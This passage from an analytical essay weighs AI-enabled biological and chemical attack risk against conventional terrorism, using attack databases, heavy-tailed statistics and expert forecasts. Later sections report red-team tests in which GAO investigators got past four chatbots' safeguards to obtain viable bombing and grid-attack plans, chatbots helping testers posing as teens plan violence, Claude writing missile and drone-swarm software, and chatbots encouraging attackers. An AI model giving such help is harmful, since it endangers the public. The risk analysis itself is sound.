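McVeigh and one main accomplice spent a few thousand dollars on the Oklahoma City truck bomb, which killed about eight times as many people as Aum's sarin attacks. In the mid-1990s, explosives were a far more effective choice for anyone who only wanted to kill people.

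Most of Aum's failures were specific mistakes in purification, delivery and the choice of bacterial strain, which a more competent group might have avoided, so they don't show that nerve agents are inherently ineffective. People who worry about AI and CBRN weapons fear that a model could help with this kind of troubleshooting, while skeptics reply that practical laboratory experience would have helped Aum more than better instructions. The case fits both views, because Aum had money and trained chemists but neither modern AI nor much experience making weapons.

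### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters caused deaths. The GTD and START's CBRN data include a few more deaths, but the totals are so small that classifying one or two poisonings differently can noticeably change the result.

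The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, had sent the letters alone. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of training and access to a professional laboratory and a virulent strain, so the case is weak evidence about how far the novice with a chatbot described in several frameworks could get.

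The way the spores were delivered can explain the low toll. Their quality was high, whereas poor material partly explains Aum's low toll. The letters held only a few grams of powder, mostly reached people who opened or sorted mail, and warned recipients by either naming anthrax or telling them to take penicillin. Health officials then gave antibiotics to thousands of people who might have inhaled spores. Anthrax also does not normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended once the exposure did.

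In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, sprayed from an aircraft over Washington on a calm night, could kill between one and three million people. The 2001 anthrax letters did not test that estimate, because they contained far less anthrax and nobody tried to spray it over a city.

The number of deaths also doesn't capture the full effect of the anthrax letters. By 2014 the US government was spending nearly 11 times as much on biodefense as when the letters arrived, according to Tin and colleagues. A conventional attack that killed five people would hardly have had that effect. This supports giving a biological attack more weight than its death toll suggests, though the same argument applies to September 11, which led to far greater spending.

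None of the 31 biological attacks in the GTD used an agent that spreads through the air from one person to another. The agents were anthrax, salmonella, HIV, fecal matter, and two toxins, ricin and botulinum, which cannot reproduce. Most of the attacks used non-contagious agents, so the nine deaths offer little direct information about a pandemic virus, the biological threat that worries AI companies most.

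### Conventional attacks that killed hundreds or thousands

Conventional attacks make up nearly all of the deadliest terrorism. Of the 149 attacks between 1970 and 2019 that killed more than 100 people, Tin and colleagues classed 46 as bombings, 43 as armed assaults and 23 as hostage incidents. Another 27 combined several methods. Only one was an "unarmed assault", a GTD category that includes chemical, biological and radiological attacks. It may be the chemical attack with 200 deaths in Castro-Delgado and colleagues' figures. A CBRN weapon could also have been used in one of the mixed or unexplained cases.

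Some of these attacks required little technology. Gunmen in Mumbai killed 172 people in 2008, and at least 348 died in the siege of a school in Beslan, Russia, in 2004, according to *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents*. A truck bomb in Mogadishu killed nearly 600 people in October 2017. On October 7, 2023, after the period these studies cover, attackers led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel, mostly with guns and other conventional weapons. Conventional attacks can therefore kill hundreds of people or more, but several of these attacks depended on large, disciplined groups.

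The September 11 attacks don't fit well into the GTD's weapon categories. START's rules for attack types rank hijacking above bombing and armed assault when an attack involves more than one method, and they count crashes at separate times or places as separate incidents. But the codebook limits the vehicle weapon category to automobiles, and an airliner full of fuel is not an explosive device in the usual sense. The hijackers' knives would count as melee weapons. None of the four CBRN definitions fits, and the National Academies describe the attack as a novel tactic combined with a conventional weapon. The deaths therefore count as conventional, but they are probably not among the 67 percent that Tin and colleagues attributed to explosives and firearms.

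September 11 is the only attack whose death toll comes close to OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands killed or gravely injured. The Tokyo attack injured thousands, but too few of them gravely to meet it. Terrorists have therefore reached the threshold about once in half a century, which is too few cases to show which kind of weapon is more likely to reach it next.

### Deaths outside the database

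The GTD leaves out most deaths from deliberate violence. According to Our World in Data, it excludes personal disputes, crime for profit and most school shootings in the United States, since the gunmen usually have no political or ideological aim. An AI company might care as much about a school shooting as about a terrorist attack, and the same safeguards could apply to both. Counting only terrorism therefore understates the deaths from conventional violence.

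Leaving out states affects both sides of the comparison. Governments kill far more people with bombs and guns than terrorists do, but they also carried out the deadliest chemical attacks. Iraqi aircraft killed up to 5,000 people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, several times as many as all the chemical attacks in the GTD combined. Halabja shows that chemical weapons can kill thousands in a day when an air force delivers them, but it is weaker evidence of what a small group could do with a model's help.

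The record also leaves out foiled plots, unless the attackers had already set out. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) estimates that between 2022 and 2025 authorities foiled 68 percent of plots involving only adults and 97 percent of those involving a minor. At the adult rate, authorities foil about two plots for every one that goes ahead. If AI helped more plotters avoid detection, attacks could rise even if nobody new took up terrorism. The institute also found that people acting alone carried out 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the last five years. At least for Western countries, that makes the frameworks' attention to individual attackers more reasonable than Hersman and Nelson suggest, though most of those individuals used conventional means.

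### Current yearly totals

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. This was the lowest toll since at least 2007 and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. More than half of the deaths occurred in the Sahel, the belt of Africa south of the Sahara. The 2025 toll is not strictly comparable with the GTD's long-run average of 6,800 because, as START warns, databases differ in their definitions and sources.

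Homicide kills far more people than terrorism. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, estimated about 458,000 victims in 2021. That was more than armed conflict and terrorism killed combined, according to UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*. The global homicide rate fell from 5.9 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.2 in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*. It fell to 5.1 in 2024, according to figures that SDG Action reproduced from the UN's latest progress report. With a world population of just under 8.2 billion, the 2024 rate implies about 415,000 deaths, roughly 75 times the toll of terrorism.

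The choice between these baselines can decide a calculation of expected harm. If AI raised terrorism deaths by 1 percent, about 56 more people would die each year. A 1 percent rise in homicides would mean about 4,150 more deaths, enough to outweigh many estimates of the risk from rare catastrophes. But applying the same percentage to both would require evidence. Many homicides follow a sudden quarrel or take place between gangs that already have guns, and a chatbot can add little to either. Terrorist attacks usually involve more planning, so AI has more opportunities to help. An estimate based on homicides therefore needs evidence of how many of the 415,000 killings involved a task that a model could have made easier.

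## What the record cannot show about rare catastrophes

The Global Terrorism Database records nine deaths from biological attacks in about half a century, but this low toll is only weak evidence that the risk of a rare catastrophe is small. If a biological attack that kills a million people had a 0.3 percent chance of happening each year, the world would still have an 86 percent chance of going fifty years without one. Fifty years without such an attack is therefore almost as likely at 0.3 percent as at zero, although the higher rate means 3,000 more expected deaths a year.

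### Heavy tails and unreliable averages

Past averages are an unreliable guide to conventional attacks too. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examined 9,101 fatal attacks between 1968 and June 2006, using a different database from START's. The attacks killed 4.35 people on average, but the deadliest, at the World Trade Center, killed 2,749. Among attacks with at least 12 deaths, the tolls followed a power law, meaning that the frequency of attacks fell by a fixed factor each time the toll doubled.

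Under a power law, the probability of an attack with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), where the exponent α sets how quickly large attacks become rare. Clauset and colleagues estimated α at 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. At that value, attacks with at least 1,000 deaths are about 24 times rarer than attacks with at least 100, and attacks with at least 10,000 are about 24 times rarer again. The bell curve that describes people's heights falls off far faster. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if heights followed a power law with the same average, 10,000 Americans would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

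Attacks in each tenfold band of death tolls kill ten times as many people as those in the band below but are 24 times rarer, so each band adds about 42 percent as many deaths as the one before. Because these additions shrink, the average is finite. The variance, which measures how widely the tolls scatter around the average, depends on the square of the toll. An attack in the next band therefore counts 100 times as much but is still only 24 times rarer, so each band adds about four times as much as the last and the sum grows without limit. In general, a power law has a finite average only if α is above 2, and a finite variance only if it is above 3. The variance of real death tolls cannot literally be infinite, because the world's population is finite, but the measured variance tends to grow as larger attacks enter the record.

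A few attacks can therefore determine the average. On the fitted curve, about one in 575 attacks with 12 or more deaths kills more than 1,200 people, but those attacks account for about 17 percent of the deaths. A record as long as this one would have about a one-in-four chance of including an attack as deadly as the one on the World Trade Center. Without such an attack, the average would usually be lower, and anyone who relied on it would underestimate how deadly terrorism is.

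This applies to guns and bombs as much as to pathogens, so heavy tails alone do not justify concentrating on biology. Clauset and colleagues also fitted each type of weapon separately, counting the injured as well as the dead. The exponent was 2.52 for explosives, 2.37 for firearms and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. Below 2 the average has no limit, but the estimate of 1.5 is very weak evidence that chemical and biological weapons are fundamentally different. It rests on 19 attacks, and the sarin attack in Tokyo accounts for about 96 percent of their casualties. Clauset and colleagues warn that the casualty figure for Tokyo is too high.

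The curve for all terrorism also cannot simply be extended to pandemics. Extended to 100,000 deaths, it gives one such attack roughly every 18,000 years, which is far rarer than most experts on biological weapons expect. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) explains that seismologists can learn about large earthquakes from small ones because the same physical processes produce both. That condition fails here because nearly all the attacks in the data used bombs or guns, which kill through different processes than a pandemic does.

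### Fifty years with no event

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability in each trial is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to fellow surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a complication rate much above 3 percent, but not a rate of 1 percent.

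For attacks, each year is a trial. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of fifty years without an event is (1 − p)^50. This is 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent, which the rule of three rounds to 3/50, or 6 percent. At one million deaths per event, a 6 percent yearly probability would mean 60,000 expected deaths a year, nearly nine times the database's average of about 6,800 for all terrorism.

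The 6 percent is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate would be a serious mistake. The same fifty years are compatible with a probability of one in a million. The rule gives 6 percent for anything that has not happened in fifty years, however far-fetched, because it uses only the number of years.

An estimate requires a prior, meaning a judgment about the probability before looking at the record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed that the estimate depends heavily on the prior when the record contains no events. Statisticians have several standard priors that are supposed to express ignorance, and the choice among them hardly matters with most data. But after fifty years without an event, one of these priors gives a yearly probability of 1.9 percent, another about 1 percent and a third zero. At a million deaths per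 event, the expected deaths per year would be 19,000, about 10,000 or zero, depending on the prior.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior that reflects what people know. For example, someone might use knowledge of laboratories and terrorist groups to set an initial annual probability of 0.3 percent, and give that estimate about as much weight as 100 years of observation. Fifty years without a catastrophe would lower the estimate to 0.2 percent, but it would still depend mostly on the prior.

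Using the upper limit out of caution can backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave a high figure for the rate of false alarms, which made her positive result weaker evidence of illness. It put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 percent, against 5.3 percent with the best estimate of the false-alarm rate. Similarly, a company that exaggerates the risk of a pandemic to be safe will assign fewer staff to other threats.

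The rule also assumes that the probability stays the same from year to year. But in 1970 no one could order synthetic DNA online or get help with an experiment from a chatbot. If only the last ten years resemble the present, the other forty are weak evidence about today's risk, and the upper limit rises from 6 percent to about 26 percent.

### How contagion changes the death toll

A bomb releases its energy at once, a nerve agent thins out as it drifts, and radioactive dust harms people who come close to it or take it into their bodies. To kill many more people with any of these weapons, an attacker needs more material, more devices or a denser crowd. A contagious pathogen can reach more people without such additions because it multiplies in those it infects. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection, which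 comes after about 100 days if each round takes five days.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls AI-enabled biological weapons a "qualitatively different threat class", partly because they replicate themselves. But not every release would start a pandemic. If, on average, each infected person infects half a person, an initial case leads to one more before the chain dies out. A modest difference in how easily a pathogen spreads can separate a local outbreak from a global one. An attacker may not know which to expect, because many people might already be immune to an old strain of influenza, and experts disagree about how well the pathogens described in published research would spread.

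*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, roughly estimates that a virus made and released by a lone attacker or a group of up to five people would have about a one in five chance of causing an epidemic. It estimates that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a plausible range of 100,000 to 10 million. On these figures, even a few real attempts would reveal little about the danger, because there is about a 50% chance that three releases in a row would all fail to cause an epidemic, and a fourth could still kill millions.

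Contagion also gives attackers a reason to hold back. A group that fights for a territory or a people can choose where to leave a bomb, but it cannot keep a virus away from its own supporters. As a result, fewer groups probably want such a weapon, mainly those that, like Aum Shinrikyo, welcome large-scale destruction. This makes an attack less likely but does not limit the toll if one succeeds.

The 1993 estimate for an anthrax attack on Washington reached a million deaths, and a nuclear explosion in a large city could come close to that, though neither weapon spreads by contagion. But the anthrax attack would need a large stock of spores, and a nuclear bomb needs scarce fissile material. The toll from a contagious virus depends much less on how much the attacker can make. The case for special treatment is therefore much stronger for pandemic pathogens than for CBRN weapons as a whole, because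 the toll from most chemical and radiological weapons, like that from conventional bombs, depends heavily on how much the attacker can make.

### What forecasters expect

Researchers cannot get a probability from the record, so they have asked people to estimate one. The largest such survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Of the experts, 78 percent had a doctorate, and 59 percent said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

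The institute asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. Participants then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a new ability. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, the median rose to 1.5 percent. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI let half of non-experts synthesize influenza, the median was 1.25 percent. The median fell back to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

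Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would put the current risk at 1.5 percent.

A second survey by the same institute casts doubt on that reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists answered a similar question after o3 had matched virologists on the test. This question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the event slightly more likely, but the median was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different people, but they evidently did not think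 a high test score increased the danger fivefold. One plausible explanation is that people in the first survey, who thought such a score was years away, imagined an AI that was much more capable in general.

Answers to the second survey varied widely around the median. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter gave 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The question also covered accidents, such as a laboratory leak, so the answers do not estimate the risk of terrorism alone.

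Righetti instead estimated the risk from its parts: how many people have the skills, how many of them would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. This gave a 0.15 percent chance per year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group, or about 2,000 expected deaths. In a future scenario where AI lets an additional 10 percent of science graduates synthesize influenza and also helps attackers plan, the chance would rise to 1.0 percent per year, with 14,000 expected deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and reached somewhat lower figures.

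| Forecast | Event | Yearly probability | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Parry and colleagues, all participants | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, later 0.2% | 0.7% if a new trial finds that AI makes novices five times as successful |
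| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year in the AI scenario. The lower end is well below the average yearly death toll from all terrorism, and the upper end is about 45 times that average. The model leaves out states, larger groups and anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

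More recent forecasts mostly cover AI catastrophes of every kind. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard that combines the predictions of four leading AI models. The combined forecast was a 6 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with individual models ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The institute's panel of human experts had estimated 2 percent a few months earlier. The AI forecasts deserve some weight, because an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July. But the four models were trained on much of the same writing, so their forecasts are not independent.

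In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. Their examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Losses that large are far easier to reach than a million deaths, since a severe cyberattack or financial crash might cause them without killing anyone. The estimates are therefore not forecasts of mass deaths.

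### Whether the forecasts are more than guesses

Skeptics object that nobody can know such numbers, and that anyone can justify any priority by multiplying a guessed probability by a large enough toll. The surveys give this objection considerable support. If an epidemic would kill a million people, an annual probability of 0.005 percent means 50 expected deaths a year, and 1 percent means 10,000. The first figure is trivial next to conventional terrorism's average and the second exceeds it, yet both probabilities come from the middle of the same panel. Varying the assumed toll from 100,000 to 10 million widens the range by another factor of 100.

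There is also little to check the forecasts against. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have not occurred, while experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incidents. Even for cyberattacks, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can judge how much AI would help with a particular step. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that much of the research on AI and biological risk, which forecasters draw on, is speculative.

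Past attempts to forecast CBRN attacks are not reassuring. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent. Insurgents in Iraq began using chlorine bombs the next year. The forecast is too vague to score, because those bombs count as a CBRN attack taken literally, but not if the experts meant something on the scale of September 11. Forecasters can disagree even when the question is clearer. Righetti notes that two scholars, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

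The usual reply is that a company cannot avoid making an estimate. If it ignores pandemics because nobody can prove how likely they are, it is in effect guessing that the probability is close to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses this argument to defend the figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament as probably the best available. That is a reason to use the figures, but they may still be poor. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters and experts in that tournament thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters therefore do not automatically put biology first, which counts against the charge that the method can only confirm existing fears.

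Forecasters can also be tested on related questions whose answers arrive sooner. Parry and colleagues asked participants to predict the results of a trial that tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27 percent of chatbot users would complete the main tasks, but only 5 percent did. In the first survey, experts had made the opposite error, expecting AI to match virologists years later than it did. People seem to have underestimated how fast AI would gain knowledge and overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner in the laboratory. Of the 65 participants who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of opinion narrowed considerably. Forecasts that respond to evidence are better than arbitrary guesses, even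 if they remain rough.

The wide disagreement does not justify choosing the lowest figure, because expected harm depends on the average of all the plausible probabilities, weighted by how plausible each is. In the second survey, a quarter of the answers were at least 1 percent and another quarter were at least 0.3 percent, so the simple average must have been above 0.3 percent even if everyone else had said zero. To get a much lower number, a skeptic has to explain why the high answers deserve less weight. There is some evidence that they do, since the 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18 percent before it and 0.10 percent after. But the group is small, and skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting an attack.

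Even a 0.1 percent chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people would mean an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, more than a hundred times the total deaths from biological terrorism recorded in the whole database.

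## What AI adds to conventional attacks

Conventional attacks kill so many people that a modest increase could add as many deaths as forecasters expect from engineered pandemics. An 18 percent rise in terrorism deaths from the 2025 level would match 1,000 expected pandemic deaths a year, as would a rise in homicides of about a quarter of one percent. Whether AI causes increases of that size depends on what holds attackers back today and how often a chatbot can remove that obstacle.

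AI could increase deaths from conventional attacks by leading more people to attempt them, by helping more of them succeed, or by making each successful attack deadlier. Total deaths equal the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average deaths per success, so these effects compound. If AI raised all three by 10 percent, deaths would rise by 33 percent.

AI can increase deaths from attacks even if the average success rate falls. Suppose 100 people a year attempt attacks, 30 succeed, and each success kills five people. If 50 novices then attempt attacks because of AI and only five succeed, the average success rate falls from 30 to 23 percent, but 25 more people die. A series of failed AI-assisted plots would therefore not prove that AI is harmless, because some of the plotters might not have attempted an attack without it.

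AI may also change which weapons attackers choose. If chatbots led some would-be gunmen to try bombs instead, and most of the bombs failed, the death toll could fall.

### What holds attackers back at each stage

An attacker has to form the intent, choose a target, get materials, prepare the weapon, pick a time and avoid detection. Lack of information rarely prevents someone from forming the intent. Many people own guns, and almost none of them commit a massacre. But a chatbot could affect intent by encouraging a lonely or angry person for months. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot whose replies encouraged the plan. Before he started using it, however, he had applied for jobs that would bring him close to the royal family, so the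 chatbot probably strengthened an intention he already had.

People who want to kill at random seldom need help finding a target, and school shooters usually attack a school they know. Someone who wants to kill a particular person may not know where the victim lives, and AI can supply that information. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic gave six models a week of public posts from each of 1,697 social media users. For 135 users, or 8 percent, at least one model reliably came within a kilometer of the person's likely home, although Anthropic attributed 23 of those results mostly to luck. Attacking infrastructure also takes some knowledge of which parts matter, but people have done it without AI. In December 2022, gunfire at two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000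 customers.

Getting materials for an attack depends much more on money, laws and suppliers than on knowledge. A chatbot doesn't help a teenager take a gun from a parent's closet, and it can't make a chemical supplier less suspicious of a stranger. AI can do more for buyers who already have money and contacts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used the model to find middlemen for goods under European export controls.

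Advice could help a novice bomber most with construction. Faisal Shahzad trained with militants in Pakistan, but his car bomb still failed in New York's Times Square in 2010. At Columbine High School in 1999, the attackers killed 13 people with guns, but their largest bombs, which could have killed hundreds, failed. Unlike a printed manual, a chatbot can answer a question about a particular mistake, so AI might raise both the success rate and the number of deaths. It might also give a wrong answer that ruins the device or kills its maker. People who attack with guns, vehicles or knives have almost nothing to build, so AI has much less to improve.

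Choosing when to attack rarely takes special knowledge, since schools, concert halls and sports teams publish their schedules. Avoiding detection is harder. If AI reduced the share of adults' plots that authorities foil from 68 to 58 percent, the number going ahead would rise by nearly a third. Plotters often give themselves away by looking for partners or advice, and a chatbot could replace some of those people. But the conversation leaves a record, which the AI company may read before the attack and the police may read afterward. A plotter who confides in a chatbot could be easier to catch than one who works alone from books.

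### The Government Accountability Office test

The most prominent test of chatbots and conventional attacks comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each chatbot a scenario, either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814).

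Each of the four chatbots took under 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO judged feasible. Two plans used a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two used a drone and firearms to damage the grid and cause economic harm. All four chatbots suggested specific targets in major US cities, and three also suggested when to attack. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

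Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO got past them each time. One company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. It said that about a third drew harmless answers, a third were refused, and the rest were redirected to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, replied that the investigators still got what they wanted.

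GAO said the chatbots had turned existing information into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If GAO is right, the chatbots mainly save attackers time. Faster planning could increase attempts, because some people would otherwise lose interest during months of research, and it could leave police less time to discover a plot. It would matter little to a patient attacker and would not necessarily make an attack deadlier.

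However, the test did not measure how much time AI saves. That would require a comparison group, such as equally experienced investigators given the same assignment but only a search engine. If such a group finished in two days, the saving would be much smaller than GAO suggests. GAO acknowledges that the time can vary with the user's experience. Professional investigators who know how to get past safeguards may not resemble the novices described in the frameworks.

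There were also too few trials to estimate success rates precisely. A true success rate of 47 percent would still produce four successes in four attempts about one time in twenty, so rates as low as that are compatible with the results at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For any single chatbot, one success in one attempt is compatible with a rate as low as 5 percent. The results therefore can't be used to rank the four models, and Anthropic objected to comparing them.

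Nobody carried out the plans, so GAO could not observe the later stages. Its investigators did not have to mix or assemble anything, and they faced no risk of arrest or injury. Expert approval shows that a plan is sound, but much can go wrong in carrying it out, as it did for Shahzad even though he had training. The test is good evidence that safeguards on four leading chatbots had gaps in spring 2026, but weak evidence about how many more attacks would succeed.

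An earlier test included more conversations but provided even weaker evidence about uplift. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). On average, the ten gave "actionable assistance" about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence 12 percent of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The results varied widely. Perplexity assisted 100 percent of the time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of cases. These figures measure how often a chatbot complies, which can be high even when its help provides very little uplift. In one example, ChatGPT offered campus maps, which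 colleges post on their own websites.

### The Yemen weapons group

Anthropic's report on misuse contains stronger evidence of practical help, though the people helped were far from novices. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It helped them write software to steer and stabilize a missile in flight and run simulations to test that software. They ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

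Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours members were asking Claude to help them work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts it had linked to the group, but by then members had built simulation tools that run offline, without Claude.

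This account relies entirely on Anthropic's own records, which are good evidence of what the group asked for but poor evidence of what happened at the launch site or what the group's members could have done without Claude. Anthropic doesn't name the organization behind the group. The Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, had already fired ballistic missiles at Israel, about 1,600 kilometers away at the nearest point. If the group worked for the Houthis, Claude was probably speeding up an existing missile program.

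The report describes five other operations involving conventional weapons, three in China and two in Russia. In one, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew. This is the closest known case to AI letting a few people do the work of a large organization, which is how a conventional attack might reach OpenAI's severity floor.

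In the four cases of weapons development, including the Yemeni one, Anthropic found that the users already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. They mostly lacked programmers, or wanted to save time and money on programming. This supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint about the focus on lone attackers. Software is also an unusual part of weapons work because a model can produce the finished component, not just advice on how to make it.

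Anthropic tested AI models by having them write flight software for a simulated drone that had to hit a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly colored car on 80 percent of launches and the same car on the move on 47 percent. For Sonnet 5, a weaker model, the rates were 5 percent for the parked car and zero for the moving one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, hit the parked car on 15 percent of launches. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evasive vehicle, and across all nine test settings even Opus 5 succeeded on only 20 percent of launches.

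Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models from a year earlier "just wouldn't be as good" at optimizing a drone or a missile's software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The gap between Sonnet 5's and Opus 5's test scores makes that plausible. Anthropic cautions that the tests do not measure uplift directly and that materials and manufacturing still constrain attackers. It also regards the scores as a minimum, because the models had no internet access and no human partner to correct their mistakes.

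### Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher, injured 27 other people and killed herself.

The evidence of what OpenAI knew is much better than the evidence of what ChatGPT contributed. The company's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 over conversations that described gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some saw a sign of real danger, The Standard reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Van Rootselaar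 then opened a second account, which the company later admitted, according to *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police, DW reported.

Survivors allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). By late September, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from affected families and another from the province. No court has yet ruled on whether the company could have prevented the shooting.

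The claims about ChatGPT's advice come mainly from a September article in *Mother Jones*. It alleged that the chatbot had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, but the magazine did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). A California judge has ordered the conversations made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (December 5, 2026). Their release should establish what ChatGPT wrote, but it will be harder to determine whether it changed what Van Rootselaar did. If the months of conversation strengthened her intent, AI may have contributed to an additional attack. If she had already decided to attack, any effect would be on the number of deaths, and shooters without chatbots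 have killed more people at a single school.

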